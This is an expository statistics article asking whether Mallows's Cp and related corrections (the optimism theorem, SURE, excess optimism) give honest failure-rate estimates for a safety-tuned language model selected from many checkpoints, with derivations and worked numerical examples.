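# Does Mallows's Cp give an honest error estimate for a safety-tuned model chosen from many checkpoints?

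## What is being estimated, and how a checkpoint is chosen

Mallows's Cp, which the statistician Colin Mallows discussed in a 1973 paper, is a statistic for judging regression models. A regression model looks more accurate on the data used to fit it than it will on new data. Cp corrects for this by adding a penalty that grows with the model's flexibility, and statisticians use the result both to estimate a model's error and to choose between models. Developers of large language models seem to face the same problem. They train a model to refuse harmful requests, save many versions during training, test those versions for safety and release the one with the best score. They then want to estimate how often it will fail. Whether a correction like Cp can give them that estimate depends on which error they mean and on how they used the safety tests in making the model.

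### Fine-tuning, checkpoints and safety evaluations

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Its developer then fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a much smaller and more deliberately chosen set of examples. Each example pairs an input, called the prompt, with a label, such as an answer that a person or another model has written or approved. In safety fine-tuning, many prompts are harmful or delicate requests, and the labels show the behavior the developer wants. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes this stage as an effort to align the model's behavior with a written constitution.

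Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in small steps. A checkpoint is a copy of those weights saved at one point in a run. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, saved one every 25 steps and another at the end, giving 10, 11 or 31 candidates per run. A developer who tries several data mixtures or learning rates has candidates from all of those runs, and usually keeps only one. The simplest rule is to keep the last checkpoint. Other rules keep the one with the lowest loss on a set of validation examples, or the one whose generated answers score best. The choice can matter. Across the 75 runs that Chang and colleagues examined, most of them on mathematics, the median accuracy gap between a run's best and worst checkpoint was 3.5 percentage points.

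The simplest safety evaluation is a list of n prompts. The model answers each one, a grader marks the answer as a pass or a fail, and the number of fails divided by n is the measured failure rate. The grader may be a person, a keyword filter or, often, another language model. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), a study of how benign fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety, tested its checkpoints on three public prompt sets and used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to score the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. Anthropic tests prompts from 16 policy areas in seven languages and publishes the share of answers that did not facilitate the harm requested. For Fable 5.1, without a system prompt (the standing instructions a product places before the user's message), that share was 94.67%, a failure rate of 5.33%. The failure rate depends partly on the grader. Anthropic grades strictly, and many of the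 answers about illegal drugs that it counted as failures discouraged drug use but included procedural detail.

Scoring many checkpoints takes little work. *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a software toolkit for safety-tuning research, accepts a list of checkpoints, runs all the chosen evaluators on each one and prints the results in a single table, where the lowest failure rate is easy to find.

### From training error to deployment error

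The question "How often will it fail?" has several possible meanings, and statisticians have precise terms for most of them. The definitions come from regression, where a model $\hat f$ predicts a number $y$ from an input $x$ and the loss is the squared difference between prediction and label. They also apply to other losses, including the 0 or 1 of a pass-or-fail grade. In the formulas, $n$ is the number of training examples.

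Training error is the average loss on the examples used to fit the model:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(y_i-\hat f(x_i)\bigr)^2$$

It flatters the model, because fitting adjusts the model to these very labels, including whatever is accidental in them.

In-sample error keeps the inputs and replaces the labels. Curth (2024), in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, writes it as

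$$\mathbb{E}_{\tilde y}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(\tilde y_i-\hat f(x_i)\bigr)^2\right]$$

where each $\tilde y_i$ is a fresh label drawn at the old input $x_i$. In fine-tuning terms, the prompts stay as they were and a second annotator writes new answers to them. Statisticians also call this fixed-X error, and it is the quantity that Cp estimates.

For out-of-sample error, or random-X error, the inputs change too. It is the expected value of $(y_0-\hat f(x_0))^2$ for a new pair $(x_0, y_0)$ drawn from the same distribution as the training data. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017) argue in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* that this is the more realistic target for prediction, since a model in use is seldom given exactly the inputs it was trained on. They prove that for least squares regression, out-of-sample error is never smaller than in-sample error. It can be smaller for ridge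 regression, which shrinks the fitted coefficients, when the shrinkage is heavy.

One-nearest-neighbor prediction, which copies the label of the closest training example, shows how much these quantities can differ. At a training input, the closest example is that input itself, so the training error is zero. With fresh labels at the same inputs, the error rises to $2\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in a label, because the copied label and the fresh label each contribute $\sigma^2$. At a new input, the closest training example generally has a different input, and this mismatch adds error that more careful labeling would not remove. In Curth's simulations, predictors that copy from only a few neighbors do worse out of sample than in sample. *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026) proves results for both in-sample and out-of-sample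 error, and notes that guarantees for one do not in general imply guarantees for the other without further assumptions about the inputs.

Both in-sample and out-of-sample error are expectations, which cannot be observed directly. A developer can measure held-out error, the average loss on a finite set of examples not used in fitting. If those examples come from the training distribution, their average loss estimates the out-of-sample error. Safety prompts often come from other sources, such as a public benchmark or a team of policy experts. The average then estimates the failure rate over whatever larger population of prompts the evaluation represents. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US standards institute, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the fixed list of questions, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance across the wider universe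 of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second, because the second must account for the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions.

Deployment error is the rate of undesired behavior in real use, where inputs come from users and other software rather than from evaluators. It can be lower or higher than the error measured in testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on prompts built around cases that earlier models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average production traffic, which is mostly easier. OpenAI's *GPT-Live* system card, for a family of voice models, warns that strong performance on invented test prompts may not carry over to production. Error can also depend heavily on the text around a prompt. Adding the system prompt from Anthropic's consumer product reduced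 Fable 5.1's failure rate on harmful requests from 5.33% to 0.47%, with no change to the weights.

### A running example

Suppose a developer has 20 checkpoints and a safety evaluation of 500 prompts, none of which appeared in the training data. The developer runs each checkpoint on all 500 prompts and releases the one with the lowest measured failure rate. Suppose also that every checkpoint has a true failure rate of 2%, meaning it would fail on 2% of the population of prompts from which the 500 were randomly sampled.

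The numbers are invented but plausible. Twenty candidates is within the range in Chang and colleagues' runs, and a 2% failure rate is between the rates Anthropic published for its recent models without a system prompt (2.9% to 5.3%) and for its consumer product (about 0.5% to 1.5%).

Each checkpoint should fail on about 10 of the 500 prompts, but the count will vary by chance. Miller, in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), treats the questions in an evaluation as random draws from a very large unseen population, and gives the standard error of a pass-or-fail average as $\sqrt{\bar s(1-\bar s)/n}$, where $\bar s$ is the measured rate. At a rate of 2% on 500 prompts, the standard error is 0.63 percentage points, or about three prompts. One checkpoint may well fail on 7 prompts and another on 13 even if they are equally safe. The 20 scores are also correlated, since neighboring checkpoints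 are likely to fail on the same prompts. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) develops tests for this case, where more than two models answer the same questions.

For simplicity, all the checkpoints have the same true failure rate. The released model therefore fails on 2% of such prompts whichever checkpoint the developer picks, so the right answer is known in advance. The selected checkpoint's score will usually be below 2%, because it was selected for its low score.

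### Three ways an evaluation can touch a model

The developer in the example kept the evaluation prompts out of the training data. This rules out one way the evaluation could lose its independence from the model, but two others remain.

The most direct way for an evaluation score to become a training error is for the model to train on the test items. If the prompts and their approved answers get into the fine-tuning data, the model fits them like the rest of that data. This can happen by accident when a large corpus includes a public benchmark. As a precaution, NIST doesn't give developers access to the test data in a new evaluation program, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* (July 2026). Training on prompts that closely resemble the test items raises a milder version of the same concern. OpenAI used automated attackers to write the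 jailbreak prompts for its tests of GPT-6 Astra, and half of those prompts came from an attacker that had produced none of the training data.

A developer can also leave training alone and use the scores only to choose among finished checkpoints, as in the running example. The evaluation then determines which set of weights is kept but does not change any weights. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) had eight checkpoints per setting and one bank of 100 prompts, and remarked that picking the checkpoint with the best score on that bank "would be train-on-test". It instead split the bank in half 200 times, choosing on one half and scoring on the other. In this case, choosing on the full bank had not inflated the reported scores. The phrase "train-on-test" conflates choosing on a test with training on it, which distort the score in different ways and need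 different remedies.

The scores can also guide further training. Suppose the developer sees a cluster of failures on questions about drugs, adds training examples on that subject, trains again and measures the new checkpoints on the same 500 prompts. The developer's decisions bring information about the prompts into the training data, even though the prompts themselves are never added. This is adaptive reuse of the evaluation, and it means that the list of candidates was not fixed before anyone saw a score. Developers commonly have the opportunity to do this. For example, xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) says that the company ran safety evaluations throughout the model's training.

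Cp was designed for models scored on the same items they were trained on. Its penalty measures how much fitting to the training labels lowers a model's measured error, so it has nothing to correct in the running example, where the model never trained on the prompts. Statisticians also use Cp to choose between models, but they calculate each model's penalty as if it were the only candidate. The penalty therefore does not correct the bias from choosing among 20 candidates.

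### What "honest" means

An error estimate is honest, in the sense used from here on, if on average it does not fall below the true error of the model actually released, and if it comes with a statement of its uncertainty. Write $\hat R$ for the published failure rate and $R$ for the true failure rate of the released checkpoint. The first condition is then

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat R-R\bigr]\ge 0$$

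where the average runs over repetitions of the whole procedure, with new evaluation prompts and a new choice of checkpoint each time. A single estimate may fall short by bad luck without being dishonest. The condition is one-sided because the two mistakes have different costs. Overstating the failure rate may delay a release or add an unneeded safeguard, while understating it puts a model into use on a false assurance.

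Cross-validation estimates error by repeatedly fitting a model on part of the data and testing it on the rest. In *Cross-validation*, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) proved that for least squares regression this estimates the average error of models fitted to other training sets from the same population, rather than the error of the particular model in hand. They also show that Cp has the same property. That average is useful for comparing training methods, but a developer about to release one set of weights needs the failure rate of those weights. Once the weights are final, testing them on a new random sample of prompts gives an unbiased estimate of that rate.

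The condition also requires stating the uncertainty, because a developer could otherwise meet the first half by always publishing a failure rate of 100%, which never understates the true rate but is uninformative. A stated margin can still be too narrow. Evaluation questions often come in groups, such as several questions about one passage or one prompt in seven languages, and a group holds less information than the same number of unrelated questions. Miller found that margins allowing for this can be more than three times as wide as margins that treat the questions as independent. The claim also has to name the population $R$ refers to, because an estimate can be honest about prompts like those in the evaluation and still be badly wrong about deployment.

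An honest error estimate does not show that the developer picked a good checkpoint. A developer who chose a checkpoint at random and tested it on fresh prompts would have an honest estimate even if the model was poor, whereas publishing the evaluation score used to pick the best of the 20 could give a misleading estimate for an excellent model. Chang and colleagues measured the quality of the choice separately from the accuracy of the estimate. When they chose the most accurate checkpoint on one half of a test set, it beat the final checkpoint by 1.33 percentage points on that half and by 0.05 on the other, so most of the apparent gain came from scoring on the items used to choose. In a separate analysis of 60 mathematical runs, they chose by accuracy on independent validation data, and the gain over keeping the last checkpoint was 0.01 points, with a 95% interval from −0.33 to +0.35. Those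 runs used arithmetic and algebra problems, where failures are far more common than a safety team would accept, so the sizes of these gains may not transfer to safety evaluations.

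## How Mallows's Cp corrects training error

The penalty in Cp estimates the model's optimism, the expected amount by which its training error falls below its in-sample error. Optimism has an exact formula, but one quantity in it, the degrees of freedom, is trivial to calculate for some fitting methods and very hard to estimate for others.

### The optimism theorem

Suppose annotators rate the harmfulness of $n$ answers on a numerical scale, one annotator per answer, and a developer fits a regression that predicts the rating from features of the answer. The rating of answer $i$ is a mean plus noise:

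$$y_i=\mu_i+\varepsilon_i$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the average rating that a large pool of annotators would give the answer, and the noise $\varepsilon_i$ is this annotator's deviation from that average, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. A second annotator who rates the same answer gives a fresh label, $\tilde y_i=\mu_i+\tilde\varepsilon_i$. The fitted value $\hat y_i$ is the model's prediction for answer $i$.

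The fresh label differs from the fitted value by $\tilde\varepsilon_i+(\mu_i-\hat y_i)$. Squaring this gives two squared terms and a cross term, $2\tilde\varepsilon_i(\mu_i-\hat y_i)$. The second annotator had no part in the fit, so $\tilde\varepsilon_i$ is independent of $\hat y_i$ and the cross term averages to zero:

$$\mathbb{E}(\tilde y_i-\hat y_i)^2=\sigma^2+\mathbb{E}(\mu_i-\hat y_i)^2$$

With the original label the cross term does not vanish, because the developer used that label to fit the model. If the first annotator rated an answer too high, the fitted value will usually be too high as well, and the two errors partly cancel:

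$$\mathbb{E}(y_i-\hat y_i)^2=\sigma^2+\mathbb{E}(\mu_i-\hat y_i)^2-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(y_i,\hat y_i)$$

Subtracting this equation from the one before it, and averaging over the $n$ examples, gives the optimism:

$$\text{optimism}=\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Cov}(y_i,\hat y_i)=\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\,\mathrm{df},\qquad \mathrm{df}=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Cov}(y_i,\hat y_i)$$

This is Bradley Efron's optimism theorem. *How Biased is the Apparent Error Rate of a Prediction Rule?* (Efron, 1986) introduced the term and focused on labels that are 0 or 1. The steps above follow the proof for numerical labels in *Effective Degrees of Freedom* (Janson, Fithian and Hastie, 2013).

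*Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (Patil, Du and Tibshirani, 2024) states that the theorem holds "without any assumptions" on the fitting method, so it applies however the developer arrived at the fitted values. The noise does not have to follow a bell curve either. A neural network therefore has effective degrees of freedom in exactly the same sense as a straight line.

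Two extreme cases show what the covariance measures. A model that predicts a rating of 3 for every answer, regardless of the labels, has zero degrees of freedom, so its training error needs no correction. A model that reproduces every training label has $n$ degrees of freedom, since the covariance of a label with itself is $\sigma^2$. Its optimism is $2\sigma^2$, as in the earlier example of one-nearest-neighbor prediction.

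### Counting degrees of freedom

The covariances are averages over many sets of labels that the annotators might have given, but the developer has only one set and must find the degrees of freedom another way. *Excess Optimism* (Tibshirani and Rosset, 2016) points out that any unbiased estimate of the degrees of freedom yields an unbiased estimate of in-sample error. For some methods, the developer can calculate the exact value with algebra.

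Least squares regression is the simplest case. Let $X$ be the table of inputs, with one row per example and one column for each of $p$ predictors (including a column of ones if the model has an intercept), and suppose that no column is a combination of the others. The fitted values are then a fixed matrix times the labels:

$$\hat y=Hy,\qquad H=X(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top$$

Each fitted value is a weighted sum of all the labels, and $H_{ii}$ is the weight on example $i$'s own label. The noise in the other labels is unrelated to the noise in $y_i$, so $\mathrm{Cov}(y_i,\hat y_i)=\sigma^2H_{ii}$. The degrees of freedom are thus the sum of the diagonal entries of $H$, or its trace. Reordering the product inside the trace gives the trace of a $p\times p$ identity matrix, which is $p$. Least squares with $p$ predictors therefore has exactly $p$ degrees of freedom, even if the true relationship is not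 linear.

The theorem has a factor of 2 because fitting noise lowers the training error and raises the in-sample error by the same amount. If the linear model is correct, fitting the noise in $p$ directions lowers the expected training error from $\sigma^2$ to $\sigma^2(1-p/n)$. It also makes predictions worse for new labels on the same inputs, which raises the expected in-sample error from $\sigma^2$ to $\sigma^2(1+p/n)$. The gap between the two errors is $2\sigma^2p/n$.

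The argument requires only that the matrix not depend on the labels, so it covers every linear smoother $\hat y=Sy$, with degrees of freedom equal to the trace of $S$. For example, a nearest-neighbor prediction averages the labels of the $k$ nearest training examples. Each of the $n$ training examples is one of its own neighbors and gets weight $1/k$, so the trace is $n/k$. With 100 examples and five neighbors, that is 20 degrees of freedom. Patil and colleagues interpret degrees of freedom as the number of predictors that would give least squares the same optimism, so averaging over five neighbors is as optimistic on these 100 examples as a least-squares regression on 20 predictors.

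Ridge regression gives fractional contributions. If a constant $\gamma$ sets the amount of shrinkage, the degrees of freedom are

$$\mathrm{df}_\gamma=\sum_{j=1}^{p}\frac{e_j}{e_j+\gamma}$$

where the $e_j$ are the eigenvalues of $X^\top X$, which measure how much the inputs vary in each of $p$ directions. With $\gamma=0$ every direction counts fully and the sum is $p$. A direction whose eigenvalue equals $\gamma$ counts as one half, and a direction in which the inputs hardly vary counts for almost nothing.

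### Mallows's formula

Mallows (1973), in *Some Comments on Cp*, considers an analyst who has measured many predictors and is thinking of using only $p$ of them. The statistic for such a subset is

$$C_p=\frac{\mathrm{RSS}}{\hat\sigma^2}-n+2p$$

where RSS, the residual sum of squares, is $n$ times the training error and $\hat\sigma^2$ is an estimate of the noise variance. Cp estimates the total squared distance between the fitted values and the true means, in multiples of $\sigma^2$. If the chosen predictors are sufficient, RSS averages $(n-p)\sigma^2$ and Cp should be close to $p$. Missing an important predictor pushes it higher. Mallows suggested plotting Cp against $p$ for many subsets, and chose the letter C to honor Cuthbert Daniel, with whom he had discussed the idea around Christmas 1963.

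A developer who wants an error estimate needs the same statistic in units of error:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Err}}=\text{training error}+\frac{2\hat\sigma^2p}{n}=\hat\sigma^2\left(1+\frac{C_p}{n}\right)$$

Both versions rank models in the same order, as long as the analyst uses the same $\hat\sigma^2$ for all of them. *Focused Relative Risk Information Criterion for Variable Selection in Linear Regression* (2026) notes several equivalent or nearly equivalent definitions of Cp, and shows that Cp differs only by a sign and a constant from an approximation to Akaike's information criterion (AIC), another common score for choosing models.

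A small simulation from *Resampling Plans and the Estimation of Prediction Error* (2021) provides numbers for an example. It has 20 data points scattered around a known curve, with a noise variance of 2. A fourth-degree polynomial, which has five coefficients, fits them with a training error of 1.99. With $n=20$, $p=5$ and $\sigma^2=2$, the correction is

$$\frac{2\times2\times5}{20}=1.00$$

and the corrected error is 2.99. In Mallows's units, RSS is 39.8, so $C_p=39.8/2-20+10=9.9$.

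Because the curve is known, we can calculate this polynomial's actual in-sample error, which is 2.40. The training error was 0.41 too low and the corrected figure is 0.59 too high, so the correction made the estimate less accurate here. (Leaving out one point at a time, a form of cross-validation, gave 3.59, which is even further off.) This result is consistent with the theorem, which concerns averages over repeated sets of labels. If a fourth-degree polynomial could match the curve exactly, the training error would average 1.5 and the in-sample error 2.5, exactly 1.00 apart. But with 20 points the training error has a standard deviation of about 0.55, and this sample happened to give a high one. Adding a constant doesn't reduce that scatter. So Cp meets the first condition for honesty, with in-sample error as the target, but a developer who published 2.99 without a margin of error would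 not meet the second.

Mallows also extended the statistic to ridge regression and other linear estimates by replacing $p$ in the penalty with the trace. For a data set with ten predictors, Arthur Hoerl and Robert Kennard, who invented ridge regression, had recommended a shrinkage constant between 0.2 and 0.3. The extended statistic gave a value closer to 0.02. This was an early sign that the penalty could be used for much more than counting predictors, though the estimates were still linear in the labels.

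### Fits that are not linear in the labels

For other methods, the most important result is due to Stein (1981), in *Estimation of the Mean of a Multivariate Normal Distribution*. If the noise is Gaussian and the fitted values change smoothly enough with the labels, then

$$\mathrm{df}=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\partial\hat y_i}{\partial y_i}\right]$$

Each derivative answers a concrete question: if one annotator had given a slightly higher rating and the developer had refitted the model, how far would the prediction for that answer have moved? The sum of these derivatives, called the divergence, is something a developer can calculate from the one set of labels at hand. Substituting it for the degrees of freedom gives Stein's unbiased risk estimate, or SURE:

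$$\widehat{\mathrm{Err}}_{\mathrm{SURE}}=\text{training error}+\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\partial\hat y_i}{\partial y_i}$$

For a linear smoother, the derivative is $S_{ii}$, so SURE reduces to the trace formula. SURE also covers nonlinear methods such as the lasso, a form of regression that sets some coefficients exactly to zero. The number of coefficients the lasso leaves nonzero is an unbiased estimate of its degrees of freedom.

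The exact requirement is weak differentiability, with finite averages for the derivatives and for the squared fitted values. *Unbiased Risk Estimation in the Normal Means Problem via Coupled Bootstrap Techniques* (Oliveira, Lei and Tibshirani, 2021) points out that this generally excludes fits that jump. For example, a regression tree splits the data at a threshold, and a tiny change in one label can move the split and shift many predictions. Between jumps the derivative can be small or zero, so the divergence misses much of the label's influence. Even where the conditions hold, the derivatives can be hard to work out.

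Simulation is the usual alternative. Efron and two other statisticians, Leo Breiman and Jianming Ye, proposed versions of the same procedure: generate artificial labels by adding noise, refit the model to them, repeat many times, and measure how closely each fitted value follows its own label. This works for linear smoothers with the right scaling. For other fits, Oliveira and colleagues found it unclear what quantity the procedure estimates. Their own method draws Gaussian noise $\omega$ with variance $\sigma^2$ and builds two sets of labels from the original one:

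$$y^{*}=y+\sqrt{\alpha}\,\omega,\qquad y^{\dagger}=y-\omega/\sqrt{\alpha}$$

The covariance between $y^{*}$ and $y^{\dagger}$ is $\sigma^2-\sigma^2=0$, and for Gaussian variables this makes them independent. The developer can therefore fit the model to $y^{*}$, test it on $y^{\dagger}$, and subtract the known contribution of the extra noise. The resulting error estimate is unbiased for any fitting method, including one whose output jumps when the data change slightly, but it applies to a slightly harder problem in which the noise variance is $(1+\alpha)\sigma^2$. A smaller $\alpha$ brings this problem closer to the real one but makes the estimate more variable, so the developer needs more draws of the extra noise and has to refit the model for each one.

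### Pass-or-fail errors and other losses

When the labels and predictions are all 0 or 1, the squared difference between them is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a mistake, so the covariance form of the theorem applies unchanged to the misclassification rate. Efron's 1986 example was a football kicker's record of 100 field-goal attempts. A logistic regression with two parameters predicted success or failure from the distance and was wrong on 31% of them, with an estimated optimism of 1.2 percentage points. The same model refitted to a random 20 of the kicks was wrong on 40%, with an estimated optimism of 6.6 points.

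Efron also tested the correction on 100 simulated data sets of 20 points each, where the true error rates were known. The training error averaged 25.4% and the true error 34.2%. The correction reduced the share of trials in which the estimate was too low from 80% to 54%, about what one would hope for from an estimate that is right on average. But it did badly within individual trials. The correlation between the estimated optimism and the actual optimism was −0.84, so the trials whose training error was furthest below the true error tended to receive the smallest corrections.

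In 2004 Efron extended the theorem to a broad class of losses, under the name of covariance penalties. The penalty is still $2/n$ times a sum of covariances, but each covariance uses a transformed version of the fitted value. For binomial deviance, the loss that logistic regression minimizes, the transformed value is the logarithm of the predicted odds. With $p$ parameters, the covariances then add up to roughly $p$, and replacing their sum with $p$ gives AIC. This approximation can be inaccurate. *Resampling Plans and the Estimation of Prediction Error* describes a simulation based on 200 transplant patients and a logistic regression with 17 parameters. The covariances added up to about 23, so a penalty based on the parameter count would have been roughly a quarter too small.

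### The assumptions behind Cp

The optimism theorem is very general, but Cp is a usable formula only under several further assumptions. A developer could satisfy some of these and violate others.

- The inputs are fixed. Mallows wrote that they "are to be taken as fixed design variables" and not as a random sample from a population. Cp therefore estimates in-sample error, not out-of-sample error. For least squares with normally distributed inputs and a correct linear model, Rosset and Tibshirani showed that moving to new inputs raises the factor of 2 in the penalty to $2+(p+1)/(n-p-1)$. With 20 examples and five predictors the factor is 2.43, and it grows rapidly as $p$ approaches $n$.

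- The noise variance is known and is the same for every example. In practice analysts estimate it, and Mallows did so from the regression that includes all the predictors. That regression then gets a Cp equal to its number of coefficients however poor it is, so Cp cannot reveal a fault in the largest model. In the polynomial example, estimating the variance from the fit itself gives 2.65 where the truth is 2, and raises the corrected error from 2.99 to 3.32. If annotators disagree more about some answers than others, the correct penalty for a linear smoother is $(2/n)\sum_i\sigma_i^2S_{ii}$, where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance for answer $i$. A single average variance makes the correction too small when the noisiest labels also have the most influence on their own fitted values.

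- The loss is squared error. Efron's extension relaxes this, but it still requires a loss that compares a label with a prediction. A classifier that marks requests as harmful or harmless fits that description. A grader's verdict on a freely written answer does not, unless someone first defines a label and a prediction for it to compare.

- The smoother matrix does not depend on the labels. If it does, its trace is no longer the degrees of freedom. Hastie (2008), in *Comment*, examined this for boosting, which builds a model in many small steps and uses the labels to decide which predictor to adjust at each one. The trace formula underestimated the true degrees of freedom in both of his examples, and by a wide margin. Janson and colleagues constructed a more extreme case with two observations and two predictors, where the analyst keeps whichever single predictor fits better. One might expect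 between one and two degrees of freedom. In one simulation there were about 5,630, because a small change in the noise could switch the choice and move the fitted values a very long way.

- The analyst fixed the model before seeing the labels. Tibshirani and Rosset stress that the corrected error is unbiased for each candidate separately, and that this generally stops being true for the candidate with the lowest corrected error. Mallows himself warned against treating the lowest point on a Cp plot as the best model.

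## What happens to the correction when the lowest score is chosen

Suppose every assumption behind Cp holds except the last, because the analyst calculates the corrected error of several candidates and reports the lowest. Each candidate's corrected error is right on average, but the reported one will usually be too low, solely because it was chosen for being the lowest.

Suppose two candidates both have a true error of 1.00, and each score independently comes out at 0.90 or 1.10 with equal probability. Both scores are unbiased, but the lower of the two averages 0.95, because it is 1.10 only when both come out high, which happens one time in four.

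The general argument is nearly as short. Write $\widehat{\mathrm{Err}}_s$ for the corrected error of candidate $s$ and $\mathrm{Err}_s$ for its true in-sample error. The lowest score can never be higher than the score of any particular candidate $t$. Averaging over repeated sets of labels gives $\mathbb{E}[\min_s\widehat{\mathrm{Err}}_s]\le\mathrm{Err}_t$, and since this is true of every $t$, it is true of the best one:

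$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\min_s\widehat{\mathrm{Err}}_s\Bigr]\le\min_s\mathrm{Err}_s$$

The two sides are equal only if the best candidate gets the lowest score every time. The argument requires only that Cp is unbiased, so it also applies to failure rates measured on separate evaluation prompts.

### Excess optimism

Tibshirani and Rosset call the resulting shortfall excess optimism. Let $\hat s$ be the candidate with the lowest score, and let $\mathrm{Err}_{\hat s}$ be the in-sample error of the whole procedure, which fits every candidate, picks the lowest score and predicts with the winner. Then

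$$\mathrm{ExOpt}=\mathrm{Err}_{\hat s}-\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\min_s\widehat{\mathrm{Err}}_s\Bigr]$$

Cp's penalty removes the ordinary optimism for any one candidate. When the analyst also uses the labels to choose among candidates, some optimism remains, which is called excess optimism.

It can also be counted in degrees of freedom. The optimism theorem also covers the procedure "try everything and keep the best", which therefore has degrees of freedom of its own. Cp's penalty instead uses the nominal degrees of freedom of whichever candidate won. The average difference is the excess degrees of freedom, or edf:

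$$\mathrm{edf}=\mathrm{df}(\text{whole procedure})-\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{df}_{\hat s}\bigr],\qquad \mathrm{ExOpt}=\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\,\mathrm{edf}$$

An analyst who knew the excess could add it to the lowest score and have an unbiased estimate again.

Excess optimism also limits how bad the choice itself can be. Let $s_0$ be the candidate with the lowest true error, which the analyst would pick if true errors were visible. Rearranging the definition and then applying the earlier inequality gives

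$$\mathrm{Err}_{\hat s}=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\min_s\widehat{\mathrm{Err}}_s\Bigr]+\mathrm{ExOpt}\le\mathrm{Err}_{s_0}+\mathrm{ExOpt}$$

If the excess optimism is 0.05, for example, the chosen model is on average at most 0.05 worse than the best fixed choice. A small excess therefore means that, on average, the error estimate is only slightly too low and the model is nearly as good as the best fixed choice.

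The inequality puts the average lowest score below the error of the best fixed candidate, but a procedure that adapts its choice to the data could in principle do better than any fixed candidate. If it did so by enough, the lowest score would be too high on average. Tibshirani and Rosset think this unlikely and have seen no example of it. They prove that the excess is never negative for three families of models, including regressions on subsets of predictors, but they have no general proof.

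### Twenty useless predictors

The size of the excess is easiest to calculate when none of the features is related to the outcome. Suppose annotators rate 100 answers for harmfulness, and an analyst has 20 features of each answer, such as its length or its number of commas. The features are unrelated to the ratings and, across the 100 answers, uncorrelated with one another. The noise variance is 1, and the true mean rating is zero, so the regressions need no intercept. The analyst considers all 1,048,576 subsets of the features as candidate models and picks the one with the lowest Cp.

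Because the predictors are uncorrelated, the analyst can decide on each separately. Including predictor $j$ lowers the residual sum of squares by $\sigma^2t_j^2$, where $t_j$ is its t-statistic, the estimated coefficient divided by its standard error. It also raises the penalty, on the same scale, by $2\sigma^2$. The model with the lowest Cp therefore keeps exactly those predictors with $t_j^2>2$. Mallows made this calculation in 1973 and pointed out that it amounts to testing each predictor at the 15.73% significance level, far more lenient than the usual 5%.

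With no signal, each $t_j$ is a standard normal variable. A useless predictor gets in with probability 0.157, so the nominal degrees of freedom average 0.157 per predictor, or about three predictors out of 20. The true degrees of freedom are larger, because only the predictors that happened to fit the noise well get in:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[t^2\,\mathbf 1\{t^2>2\}\bigr]=\underbrace{P(t^2>2)}_{0.157}+\underbrace{2\sqrt2\,\phi(\sqrt2)}_{0.415}=0.572$$

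Here $\phi$ is the standard normal density. The excess is 0.415 degrees of freedom per predictor. Multiplied by $2\sigma^2$, this makes the estimate of total squared error too low by $0.83\sigma^2$ for every candidate predictor, including the ones the analyst rejected. Breiman reached almost the same figure, $0.84\sigma^2$, by a rough calculation in 1992.

Divided over the 100 answers, the averages are as follows:

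| Quantity | Average per answer |
|---|---|
| Training error of the chosen model | 0.886 |
| Its corrected error, the lowest of all the scores | 0.948 |
| True error of the best candidate (no predictors) | 1.000 |
| True error of the chosen model | 1.114 |

The correction moves the estimate from 0.886 to 0.948, a little over a quarter of the way to the chosen model's true error. The remaining shortfall of 0.166 consists of the 0.052 by which the lowest score falls below the best candidate's error and the 0.114 by which the chosen model's true error exceeds it. An analyst who published 0.948 would be claiming a lower error than any model could achieve on these data, since the noise alone contributes 1.000.

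### The cost of searching

Each candidate has a fixed smoother matrix, as Cp requires, but the labels determine which candidate is chosen. The trace of the chosen candidate's matrix does not include the effect of this selection.

In 1998 Ye proposed applying the covariance definition to complicated procedures as a whole, including selection, and called the result generalized degrees of freedom. Ye calculated that, with uncorrelated predictors and no signal, a model that keeps the $k$ best predictors has degrees of freedom equal to the expected sum of the $k$ largest squared t-statistics. If the analyst must keep exactly one of 20 useless predictors, the largest squared t-statistic averages about 4.9, so the selected model has nearly five degrees of freedom even though it has only one coefficient.

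Tibshirani (2014), in *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search*, gave the difference a name of its own. Search degrees of freedom are the total for a least-squares fit on selected predictors, minus the average number selected. When the analyst selects by minimizing Cp, they are the same thing as the excess degrees of freedom, but the definition also covers other ways of selecting. For uncorrelated predictors, where the rule keeps every estimated coefficient larger than a threshold $t$, there is an exact formula:

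$$\mathrm{sdf}=\frac{t}{\sigma}\sum_{j=1}^{p}\left[\phi\!\left(\frac{t-\mu_j}{\sigma}\right)+\phi\!\left(\frac{t+\mu_j}{\sigma}\right)\right]$$

The $\mu_j$ are the true coefficients, with the predictors scaled so that each estimate has standard error $\sigma$. Cp's threshold is $t=\sqrt2\,\sigma$. With 100 useless predictors, this threshold gives 41.5 search degrees of freedom, close to the maximum of just over 48 at $t=\sigma$.

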